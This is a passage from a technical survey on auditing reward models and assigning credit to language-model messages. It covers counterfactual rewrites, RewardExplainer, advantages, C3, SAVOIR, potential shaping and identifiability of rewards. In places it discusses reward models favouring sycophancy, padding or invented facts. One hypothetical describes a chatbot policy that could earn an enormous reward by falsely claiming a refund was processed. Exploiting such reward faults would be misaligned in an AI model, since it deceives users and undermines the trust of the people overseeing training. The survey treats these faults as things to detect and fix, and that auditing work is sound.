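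How often a rewrite reverses a preference is an imperfect measure of how much a property matters, because it also depends on how far apart the two replies' original rewards were. A rewrite that lowers the reward by 1 point reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 3. The single rewrites can also include corrections that GPT-4o was not asked to make, and the method does not cancel out their effect.

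### RewardExplainer and open-ended explanations

A list of 15 properties covers only the preferences that someone thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read two scored replies and suggest specific reasons, called mechanisms, for the difference in scores. One example is "Directly answers the question before providing additional context".

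Another language model tests each mechanism by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. The explainer trains on the results, learning to prefer mechanisms that passed both tests. It can then suggest mechanisms for new pairs without testing them first.

The table gives the success rates for explanations of FsfairX on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each.

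| Source of the mechanisms | Adding raised the reward (%) | Removing lowered the reward (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties from Jiang and colleagues' list | 27.44 | 28.33 | 21.05 |
| GPT-4o | 45.64 | 43.51 | 35.57 |
| RewardExplainer | 65.33 | 58.55 | 48.44 |

For the other two reward models in the study, the best versions of RewardExplainer passed both tests for about 41% and 45% of mechanisms. These are clear improvements, but even a small change in the right direction counts as a success, and more than half of the mechanisms still failed at least one test.

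In a separate check, a language model was given only a mechanism and the two replies, and it could pick the higher-scoring reply for 91.56% of RewardExplainer's mechanisms for FsfairX. The tests are necessary because a mechanism can describe the winning reply accurately without being the reason it won.

An explanation can pass both tests and still be wrong about the mechanism. When asked why cattle can fly, one model gave a confused reply that mentioned cattle having wings. To make the reply direct, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose by 2.73 points. Moving the direct answer to the end of a good reply lowered its reward by only 1.31. The gain may have been larger than the loss partly because the added sentence also made a muddled reply clearly correct, which is separate from answering first.

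### Training reward models on rewrites

The same rewrites can help correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data in which neither reply showed a given fault, and had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected reply. Training on these pairs taught the reward models not to score a worse reply higher for its jargon or vagueness. Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already preferred sycophantic replies less often than people did, and the new pairs made them do so even less often.

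RewardExplainer did the same with mechanisms it had discovered, such as padding an answer or restating the user's question to seem thorough. One reward model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.22 to 78.70. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22, so most of the improvement did not depend on the rewrites.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to make reward models ignore superficial features without anyone having to list them. They used a language model to identify the qualities of a good answer to each question, and to write versions of answers that were better or worse in those qualities. To teach the reward model what to ignore, they also took pairs of answers, matched each pair with an unrelated question and labelled the two answers a tie. Neither answer helps with the new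 question, so differences in length or style should not matter.

They had considered paraphrasing answers to vary only the style, but found that a paraphrase can inadvertently change the content too. In one setting, their method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also augmented the training data reached 82.5%. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, their method did slightly worse than the earlier one in most settings.

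### Naming the property

Double rewriting can measure the effect of a property only after someone has thought of it. Language models can now help find such properties. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses one to propose possible biases and refine them repeatedly. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours replies with redundant spacing or invented facts. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable list of scoring rules. These methods can bring more properties to light, but a property that no person or model proposes still goes untested.

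The property must also make sense for the response. Reber and colleagues found that two rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". In another case, a cheerful description of a fish soup was labeled "negative". Making it more positive barely changed the reward, from 0.100 to 0.102, but the rewrite back to "negative" described the soup as disappointing and scored 0.051. Double rewriting gives sentiment an effect of 0.052 here, mostly because the second rewrite was much more negative than the original. The researchers check rewrites by eye for such cases, and concede that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

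Even a sound rewrite may not resemble anything the policy would write, and a reward model may partly ignore text inserted from elsewhere.

Finally, the wording of the instruction partly determines what the experiment measures. Asking for a "more helpful" reply leaves the rewriter to decide what helpfulness means, while asking for one that provides "additional relevant information" makes helpfulness partly a matter of length. Instructions about length are ambiguous too. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, but a longer answer has to add either information or padding. A reward model might well reward the information and penalise the padding, so the measured effect of length depends on which one the rewriter added.

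## What the policy would have done otherwise

A rewriter may produce text the policy would never write, but the policy can also supply the alternatives. To measure what the third message in a conversation contributed, an auditor can return to just before it, have the policy write the message again several times, and see how each version of the conversation ends. The message's credit is what it added over the messages the policy might have sent instead.

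Alternatives sampled from the policy in the same context fit the conversation, and nobody has to think of a property to change. Comparing an action with them also matches how reinforcement learning works. Training mostly shifts a policy towards the better actions among those it already sometimes takes, so the next update depends on how an action's reward compares with the rewards for the policy's other likely actions.

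### The advantage as an attribution

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the next message, and $R$ the reward model's score for the finished conversation. If the policy $\pi$ carries on after the message, then

$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h,a], \qquad V^\pi(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,Q^\pi(h,a), \qquad A^\pi(h,a) = Q^\pi(h,a) - V^\pi(h).$$

$Q$ is the average final reward after sending $a$. $V$ averages $Q$ over the messages the policy might send, weighted by how likely each is. The difference $A$ is the advantage, which serves here as the message's credit.

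Suppose a shop's chatbot is handling a refund request and could say one of three things next. If we weight the average reward for each option by how often the chatbot chooses it, we get $V = 0.65$.

| Message | How often the policy sends it | Average final reward | Advantage | Credit against an empty message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the order number | 60% | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| Apologises at length | 30% | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.2 |
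| Guesses the product | 10% | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.1 |

The last column uses a fixed baseline, an empty message that leads to an average reward of 0.3. Each credit is 0.35 higher than the corresponding advantage, so the order stays the same. The apology's credit changes from negative to positive because the apology is better than an empty message but worse than what this chatbot usually says.

The policy affects an advantage both by supplying the alternatives and by generating the rest of the conversation. If the chatbot never looked up the order number it asked for, asking would be worth little, even with the same reward model. When the reply to explain is the whole trajectory, nothing comes afterwards, so $Q$ is the reward model's score and the policy affects the advantage only through the average.

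### Default actions and average actions

The idea of judging an action against one that the agent did not take is older than language models. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, considered large groups of learning programs that work towards one overall score $G$. If every program receives $G$ as its payoff, it can hardly detect the effect of its own actions among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer instead gave program $i$ the difference

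$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $z$ is the set of all the programs' actions, and the second term replaces program $i$'s action with a fixed default $c_i$. Researchers now call this a difference reward. The second term doesn't depend on what program $i$ does, so any change of action that raises its payoff raises the overall score by the same amount.

That holds for any default, so the choice looks harmless. The obvious default is to remove the program. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, from 1999, compares a version of this payoff to the change in the overall score if the program "had never existed", and calls the payoff the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film.

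But the default affects how easily the programs learn. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (2003), Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people who each chose three of four music formats. The group did far worse when the default was having no formats than when it was a row of zeros. The program recorded each choice by the format a person left out, so a row of zeros meant having all four. As with images, the meaning of zero depends on the encoding.

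Wolpert and Tumer also derived the default that should make learning easiest, under some approximations. It is an average over the program's own possible actions:

$$G(z) - \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid z_{-i}\big].$$

This is an advantage for one decision, with everyone else's actions held fixed. They called it the aristocrat utility and noticed a problem with it. The average depends on how likely the program is to take each action, and those probabilities change once the program starts learning from the new payoff. The payoff is then based on outdated probabilities. They often avoided this problem by using a fixed default close to the average action. For a program with three possible moves, the default could be a third of each, which the program can't actually play.

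*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) brought the averaged action into deep reinforcement learning. Its method, COMA, trains a network, called a critic, to estimate $Q$ for every action one agent could take while its teammates' actions stay the same. It then takes the estimate for the action the agent chose and subtracts the average of all the estimates, weighted by the agent's current policy. This works when an agent has few possible actions. An agent that writes messages has far too many to list, so the average has to come from samples.

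### Comparing each step with the trajectory so far

A related approach measures how much each step changed the expected reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time. After its first step its chance of success is 0.6, after the second it is 0.2, and the third step gives a wrong answer. The steps' credits are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. They add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the expected reward of 0.5 at the start. So these credits satisfy completeness, with the policy's average reward on the problem as the baseline.

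RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets the intermediate numbers from a recurrent network that predicts a trajectory's return as it processes each step. Each step's credit is the resulting change in the prediction. This takes little compute once the network is trained, but the network learns which trajectories tend to end well, so its prediction may jump at a step that only indicates success and doesn't cause it.

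VinePPO (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates $V$ from actual runs instead of predicting it. It stops a language model's reasoning at the end of a step, has the model complete the solution several times from there, and uses the share of correct answers as the estimate. A step's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it.

For plain text, this is the same baseline the advantage uses. The value before a step is an average over everything the policy might write next, and the value after the step is the $Q$ of what the policy did write.

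The two come apart when something other than the policy also acts. If a customer replies or a search tool returns results, the value after a turn includes their contribution. For a trajectory whose turns are $t = 0, 1, \dots$, the total divides into

$$R - V(h_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t)\big] + \sum_t \big[V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t,a_t)\big].$$

The first sum contains the agent's advantages, and the second contains luck, such as an unusually helpful search result. A method that compares only $V$ before and after each turn gives the agent credit for both. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing methods often fail to separate an agent's skill from this kind of luck.

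### C3: running the alternatives to the end

Teams of language-model agents face the problem that Wolpert and Tumer studied, but in text. One agent plans, another solves, perhaps a third checks, and the team gets a single reward at the end. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate each message's advantage by running the alternatives instead of predicting how they would turn out. Their method, C3, has four steps:

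1. Freeze the policy and run the team, recording everything that the agents read and write.
2. Return to one point in the record and draw $n$ alternative messages from the frozen policy, all in the same context.
3. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish, $c$ times. The average reward $\hat Q_j$ estimates the value of alternative $j$.
4. Compare each alternative with the mean of the others.

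When every alternative gets the same number of runs, the credit is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat Q_k.$$

If four alternatives have average rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the baseline for each is the mean of the other three, their credits are +0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33. Including an alternative in its own baseline would shrink these credits by a quarter. Chen and colleagues proved that when the alternative is excluded, its credit equals the true advantage on average.

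The proof requires that the record contain everything that affects what happens next. In the experiments it does, because each agent reads only the task, fixed instructions and recorded messages. A random tool result can also be resampled, though this adds noise. But if the outcome depends on something unrecorded, such as a website that has changed since the first run, the guarantee fails.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a record of actions and outcomes can be insufficient to determine even which of two actions is better. In its example, an agent takes the first action when a hidden coin lands heads and the second when it lands tails, and it always succeeds. The first action might always work while the second works only after tails, or the second might always work while the first works only after heads. The record is the same in both cases, but the first action's average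 effect relative to the second is +1/2 in one case and −1/2 in the other.

Even with a complete record, credits estimated from a few runs are noisy. With $n$ alternatives and $c$ runs of each, the variance of each credit is $\sigma^2 n/(c(n-1))$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final reward for a given message. With four alternatives, four runs of each, and a message that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is precise enough to find large differences but not to rank similar messages.

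The number of agents can matter indirectly, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four runs into two halves and checked whether the first agent's messages ranked in the same order in both. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a team of two and 0.01 for a chain of ten. In the longer chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and its different restatements lead to almost the same results, so noise hides the very small amount of credit there is to find.

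### C3 against a learned critic

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a team of two agents, a planner and a solver, working on mathematics problems. To see how well C3 ranks alternatives, they ran each alternative another 16 times and used the average rewards as a reference. They compared C3 with a critic, a small language model that read the context and a message and predicted the average reward.

| Source of the ranking | Rank correlation with the 16-run reference |
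|---|---|
| Learned critic | 0.29 |
| C3, 4 runs per alternative | 0.69 |
| A second 16-run reference | 0.73 |

C3 agrees with a reference nearly as well as two references agree with each other, so four runs already capture most of what sixteen would. Training the critic on two or four times as much data did not close the gap.

The comparison favours C3 in one respect, since C3 and the reference estimate the same quantity by the same procedure. It shows that C3's sampling error is small, but it doesn't show that the advantage is the right quantity to estimate. The critic also learned from only 400 decision points with four alternatives each, and a larger model might do better. The result is still a reason for caution about explanations based on predicted values, because the critic's errors would go unnoticed without the extra runs.

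C3 also worked as a training signal. With messages limited to 512 tokens, teams trained with it solved 82.8% of the standard MATH500 test, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit and 69.3% for one with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, training with C3 raised accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.5%, so part of the larger gain at 512 tokens may come from learning to finish within a tight limit.

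### What deleting a message measures

A cheaper way to value an agent's message is to delete it and rerun the agents that would have read it. This is ablation with an empty message. In the notation above, ablation gives message $a$ the credit $Q(h,a) - Q(h,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty message, and the advantage is $Q(h,a) - V(h)$. The difference between the two is

$$V(h) - Q(h,\varnothing),$$

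which is the same for every message at that point. In the refund example it is 0.35. More runs measure this offset more precisely but don't remove it, as Chen and colleagues point out, because it comes from changing what the later agents read.

The offset doesn't change the ranking of alternatives at one point, but it does affect comparisons between agents or turns. Suppose the offset is 0.35 for a planner and 0.05 for a checker. A planner's message that is 0.15 worse than usual gets a credit of +0.20, while a checker's message that is 0.10 better than usual gets +0.15. The planner's message gets more credit despite being the worse piece of work, because losing the planner hurts the team more.

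Chen and colleagues estimated the offset once for each of 150 problems by deleting the first message of a three-agent team. In the 52 cases where the message clearly influenced the final answer and the alternatives had different values, the offset averaged only +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20. Some of that 0.20 is sampling noise, since each estimate depends on a limited number of runs. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference.

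Chen and colleagues call the offset a bias, which is fair if the goal is to estimate the advantage. But if an auditor wants to know what the planner's presence was worth, deletion gives the right answer.

### SAVOIR: simulated conversations and shared credit

C3 evaluates one message at a time, but in a negotiation, several remarks may succeed only together. Shapley values were designed for this situation. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines them with simulated continuations to label the utterances in role-played conversations, and trains a reward model on the labels.

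For a conversation in which the agent spoke $n$ times, the method takes a subset $S$ of the agent's utterances and rebuilds the history with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them. The agent and a simulated partner then complete the conversation from that history twice, and $v(S)$ is the average score of the two finished conversations. The method samples at most 200 subsets and fits the Shapley values by weighted regression.

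In their worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Continuing from an empty history gives a score of 5, and continuing from Mia's four utterances gives 8. The difference of 3 is divided as follows:

| Mia's utterance | Shapley value | Label after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Says she needs to win the game | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Promises to help afterwards | 0.8 | 4.17 |
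| Offers to finish in five minutes and write an outline | 1.5 | 10.00 |
| Closes the deal | 0.3 | 0.00 |

There are two baselines here. The total is an on-policy comparison, because the agent holds the conversation in its usual way when the history is empty. How that total is divided depends on deletion, because removing an utterance leaves a gap in the history instead of replacing it with something else Mia might have said. The agent can partly repair the gap when it continues, but it may be continuing from a disjointed history.

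The rescaling then changes the baseline again. It sets the lowest credit in a conversation to 0 and the highest to 10, so closing the deal gets a label of 0 even though it helped. Each label is now relative to the utterance with the least credit in the same conversation. The labels no longer add up to the total, and a 10 in one conversation may represent less credit than a 4 in another.

Feng and colleagues tested the two components separately on 14 difficult scenarios, with GPT-4o as both conversation partner and judge. The score, from 0 to 10, measures how well the agent reached its goal.

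| Method | Goal score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A language model assigns the credit directly | 6.68 | – |
| Simulated continuations only | 6.89 | 3.1% |
| Shapley values only | 6.96 | 4.2% |
| Both (SAVOIR) | 7.18 | 7.5% |

The gains nearly add up, which suggests that the components do different jobs. But there are only 14 scenarios, and the two middle rows differ by only 0.07 points. The third row is also hard to interpret, because Feng and colleagues describe it as using the original conversation's final score as $v(S)$. Taken literally, that would make $v(S)$ the same for every subset and all the Shapley values zero.

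Five human experts also compared the credits. They judged SAVOIR's fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and the language model's fairer in 15.7%. These judgments are better evidence about the explanations than the goal scores are, though people can find a division of credit convincing even when it is incorrect.

### Rerunning with the same random draws

A language model chooses its words partly at random. When C3 reruns a conversation with a different message, everything after that message involves new random draws, so the ending may change by chance. Averaging over many runs shows the message's general effect, but not whether this particular conversation would have failed with a different message and the same random draws.

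To ask what the policy would have done in a particular conversation, an experimenter can keep the random draws and change only the message. Oberst and Sontag (2019) developed a way to do this in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The sampler takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the highest total. This method selects each option with the correct probability. The experimenter can save the random numbers and reuse them after the probabilities change.

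Sharing the draws can greatly reduce the noise without changing the average credit, as long as each run on its own remains a fair sample from the policy. Suppose one message leads to success 50% of the time and another 60%. With fresh draws, only the second message succeeds in 30% of pairs of runs, and only the first succeeds in 20%. In the ideal case of shared draws, only the second succeeds in 10% of pairs, and the first never succeeds alone. The average difference is 0.1 either way, but the variance drops from 0.49 to 0.09.

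*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search tool and the grader always give the same output for the same input, so the agent's random draws are the only source of luck. A replacement message may be longer or shorter than the original, which would shift all later draws. The paper's method, TWICE, therefore labels each random number by turn, line and position within the line, so that the third turn uses the same numbers however long the second was. If the replacement matches the original word for word, the outcome is identical and the credit for that comparison is exactly zero.

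A rerun with shared draws has a weakness that a fresh one doesn't, because the probabilities alone don't determine which word the same draw would have selected. Suppose a sampler lays three words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with lengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and picks the word at a random point. The point 0.55 selects the second word. If a different message changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04, the same point selects the first word, although the second has become more likely and its odds against the first are unchanged. The Gumbel method would keep the second word. Oberst and Sontag proved that it always avoids such switches, and they consider avoiding them a reasonable requirement.

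Both samplers produce the same averages and differ only in individual cases. An experimenter can check which sampler a language model's software uses, but nobody can do this for a human customer, so an answer about what that customer would have said with the same luck depends partly on an assumption.

### Credit that changes as the policy trains

The main objection to an on-policy baseline is that it gives no credit to whatever the policy always does, as the flattery example showed. The refund chatbot shows how this develops during training. Suppose training makes the chatbot ask for the order number more and more often, while the average reward after each message stays the same.

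| Stage of training | How often it asks | $V$ | Advantage of asking | Advantage of apologising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.65 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Later | 96% | 0.785 | +0.015 | −0.285 |
| End | 100% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |

The explanation of the same message has changed even though the reward model hasn't. Averaging over many conversations wouldn't help, because advantages average to zero over the policy's own behaviour, as do Beechey and colleagues' credits for predicted return.

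An on-policy baseline also fails to show how the reward model scores responses the policy never produces. Suppose the reward model gives an enormous score to any message that falsely says the refund has already gone through. If the chatbot never sends such a message, the fault won't appear in any of the advantages. It will appear only when the policy happens to produce one during training, and an auditor would want to find it before then.

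The usual reply is that these zeros are correct as measures of credit, just as flattery got no credit when the policy always flattered. Wolpert and Tumer chose the average action as the baseline because they wanted programs to learn quickly, and for that purpose the baseline should change with the policy.

The reply is sound, but it leaves unanswered the other question of what the reward model rewards. That is a fact about the reward model, so the answer shouldn't change because a policy has trained for another day.

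Drawing the alternatives from a more stable source removes much of the difficulty. Zhang defines credit relative to a declared reference distribution of actions, and stresses that different references define different quantities. C3 draws its alternatives from the current policy, but the same four steps would work with a copy of the policy saved before training. In the refund example, asking would then keep its credit of +0.15 throughout training, provided the saved copy also finished the conversations. Otherwise, changes in the policy's later behaviour would still affect the credits. The drawback is that the old policy may have to continue conversations it would never have started.

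Samples from a saved copy of the policy can still miss rare messages. An auditor can look for them deliberately, but then the sample no longer represents the policy. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) has to correct for this because it favours alternatives that look likely to succeed. It draws several candidates from the policy, scores them, and continues one, chosen with a probability proportional to its score. If two candidates have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a 75% chance of being chosen and the second 25%. Multiplying their results by 2/3 and 2 respectively makes each candidate count equally on average. *TreeHCA* uses a simplified version of this correction in training.

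The weighting gives a fair estimate of the policy's average, which is needed to assign credit. The unweighted discoveries may be more useful for auditing the reward model. If a false claim about a refund gets an enormous score, the reward model has a fault, even if the policy would rarely make that claim.

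## Whether reward has a meaningful zero

An auditor who credits flattery with 1.5 points of a reward of 4 assumes that reward has a meaningful zero, as weight does. Reward may be more like temperature in Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. Attribution divides up the difference between two scores, and an arbitrary offset cancels out of that difference only if both scores contain the same offset, which isn't the case for many reward models and baselines.

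### A free constant for every prompt

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ depends only on $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, where $x$ is the prompt. Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score for that prompt, with a different constant for each prompt. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = [r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

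Both reward models predict the same preferences, so they fit any preference data equally well. They also rank the replies to each prompt in the same order (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Poolwise*).

The constant doesn't affect the best policy either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) considers the usual training goal of maximizing the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies this expression by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ for every reply, and this shared factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

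Attributions are also safe if the baseline keeps the prompt. If every reply to the user's question gains 10 points, the correct, flattering reply scores 14 and the blank reply 10, which still leaves 4 points to divide. But if the baseline is a reply $y'$ to another prompt $x'$, the total is

$$r'(x,y) - r'(x',y') = r(x,y) - r(x',y') + c(x) - c(x'),$$

and the last two terms can add up to any number. The same thing happens when an explanation blanks out words in the prompt, because a prompt with a missing word is a different prompt with its own constant.

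An auditor can still study the effect of a prompt by first comparing replies within each prompt. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a user's mistake makes a reward model favour agreement, and two reward models give the same scores until the mistake appears in the prompt.

| Prompt | Agreeing reply | Correcting reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mistake, both models | 1 | 4 | −3 |
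| With the mistake, first model | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| With the mistake, second model | −4 | −5 | +1 |

Adding the mistake raises the agreeing reply's score by 5 in the first model and lowers it by 5 in the second, though the models predict identical preferences. In both models, the agreeing reply goes from 3 points behind the other reply to 1 point ahead. Fein and colleagues' test of sycophancy avoids the constant by comparing which reply scores higher with and without the user's suggestion.

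The free constant also undermines the check that a fixed baseline scores near zero. For each prompt, subtracting the blank reply's score from every reply's score makes the blank reply score exactly zero without changing any predicted preferences. SPRM's criterion of an output near 0.5 is better justified, because its value function was trained to predict how often solutions are right, which fixes the level of its outputs.

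### Where developers put the zero

Some developers choose a zero for convenience. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifts the reward model's scores so that replies by human labellers average 0. A positive score then means that the model rates a reply above the average labeller reply, but the shift is the same for every prompt, so typical scores can still vary between prompts.

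*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) instead adds a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero, because the scores had fluctuated widely during training. If the term is the sum of the two squared scores in a pair, then for a given difference between them it is smallest when they lie equally far on either side of zero. That would determine $c(x)$, but it would give a pair of excellent replies the same average score as a pair of terrible ones.

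*Direct Preference Optimization* trains a policy $\pi$ directly on preferences and computes a reward from it, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. A reward of zero means that training left the reply's probability unchanged. Suppose two replies have raw rewards of 3 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time, their rewards in this form are 0.57 and −1.43. Raw rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same two numbers. If the reference policy already gives the first reply 90% of the time, they become 0.09 and −1.91. The difference is always 2, but each reward's distance from zero depends on the reference policy, which acts as a baseline.

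### Potential shaping

A reward that scores separate steps has more freedom. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policies the same. They proved that it is safe to choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to each step's reward:

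$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The added reward was meant to speed up training. For example, a potential based on distance from the goal rewards an agent for getting closer long before it arrives. They also proved that any other added reward can lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment.

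Suppose an agent moves from a start state to a middle state, earning 0, and then to the end, earning 1. With no discount, shaping with a potential of 5 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere changes the first reward to 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 and the second to 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The return is still 1. Someone reading the original rewards would credit the second step with the whole success, but after shaping they would call that step a serious mistake and the first one excellent.

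The return survives because the agent gains each intermediate potential on arrival and loses it again on leaving. Over $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from the return of every trajectory with the same start, so the difference in return between two such trajectories doesn't change. It can change for short clips, which may end where the potential isn't zero. A clip that stops at the middle state earns 0 with the original reward and 5 with the shaped one. The short trajectories in each of Wehner and colleagues' pairs start in the same state but can end in different ones, so shaping could change which one appears better rewarded.

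Shaping also leaves the advantage unchanged. It lowers the expected return from a state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does next, so $Q$ and $V$ fall by the same amount. To check this with numbers, suppose the agent can also stop at the start or at the middle, each for a reward of 0, and its policy chooses at random between continuing and stopping.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
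| First step | 0 | 5 |
| Second step | 1 | −4 |
| Return | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of the first step | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Advantage of the second step | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy if the agent can end the task early. In an endless task with a discount, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, adding a constant amounts to potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But in the example, where the agent can stop, subtracting 2 from every step gives −3 for moving and finishing and −2 for stopping at once, so the best policy becomes to stop. Zero has a clear meaning here because it is what the agent earns after the task is over. The same is true of a process reward model whose step scores are added up, because adding a positive constant to every step favours longer reasoning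 and adding a negative one favours shorter reasoning.

### What preferences can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards each kind of data cannot tell apart, even in unlimited amounts. Comparisons of whole trajectories alone cannot rule out potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. For example, they cannot distinguish rewards of 0 and 1 on a trajectory's two steps from rewards of 5 and −4. Knowing the exact return of every trajectory wouldn't help either, because both pairs add up to 1.

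Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every reply to prompt $x$ is also potential shaping. If the prompt is the starting state and the whole reply is one step to the end, the potential at the prompt is $-c(x)$. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows comparisons between trajectories with different starts, which forces all the constants to be equal. Preference datasets for chatbots usually compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt can have a different constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If nobody compared a real reply with a blank one, the blank reply's score may therefore be a guess, even when the prompt stays the same.

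Comparing fragments of trajectories can determine the absolute level of the reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step if they include comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is always zero. In the two-step example, a person comparing the first step with an empty fragment would choose at random if the step's reward were 0, but would choose the step about 99% of the time if its reward were 5.

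The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It is also unclear what someone means by preferring half a task to nothing. People tend to reward progress, so they might choose the first step because of what it leads to, and the fitted reward would then contain a potential that came from them.

Skalse and colleagues treat this kind of ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended application. An explanation can meet the same standard if it is the same for all of those rewards. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so they meet the standard for that kind of ambiguity. It can change the raw rewards of single steps, and with them any attributions of those rewards against a fixed state.

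### Showing a simpler equivalent

One response is to remove the confusing potential before anyone looks at the reward. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the potential that makes the shaped reward simplest, then display that reward in place of the original. They tried two measures of simplicity. One favours sparse rewards, which are near zero for most steps, and the other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next.

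On a 10 by 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave took a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and obscured it with shaping from several potentials, including a random one. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. It did less well on learned rewards. A reward fitted to preferences on the same grid still looked very noisy afterwards, although the goal tended to stand out a little more. In mountain car, a standard control task, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. Since the method could clean up shaped versions of the true reward there, Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. An auditor could use the method in this way to separate faults from harmless shaping.

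Which reward is simplest depends on the measure of simplicity. On the two-step path, a potential of $\phi$ at the middle state gives the steps rewards of $\phi$ and $1-\phi$. Under the smoothness measure, the simplest rewards are 0.5 and 0.5. Under the basic sparsity measure, which is the average absolute reward, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and everything in between are tied, and all are simpler than 5 and −4. If the sparsity measure also includes the option of quitting at the middle, which earns $-\phi$, then 0 and 1 are the simplest. So the credit for each step depends partly on which other steps the measure includes. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing people several simplified versions, which is sensible because no single version is the true division of credit.

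Shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find, so training on the original reward might produce a different policy from training on the displayed one. This limits every argument from equivalence, because a proof about the best policy doesn't establish which policy an algorithm will reach.

### The canonical form behind EPIC

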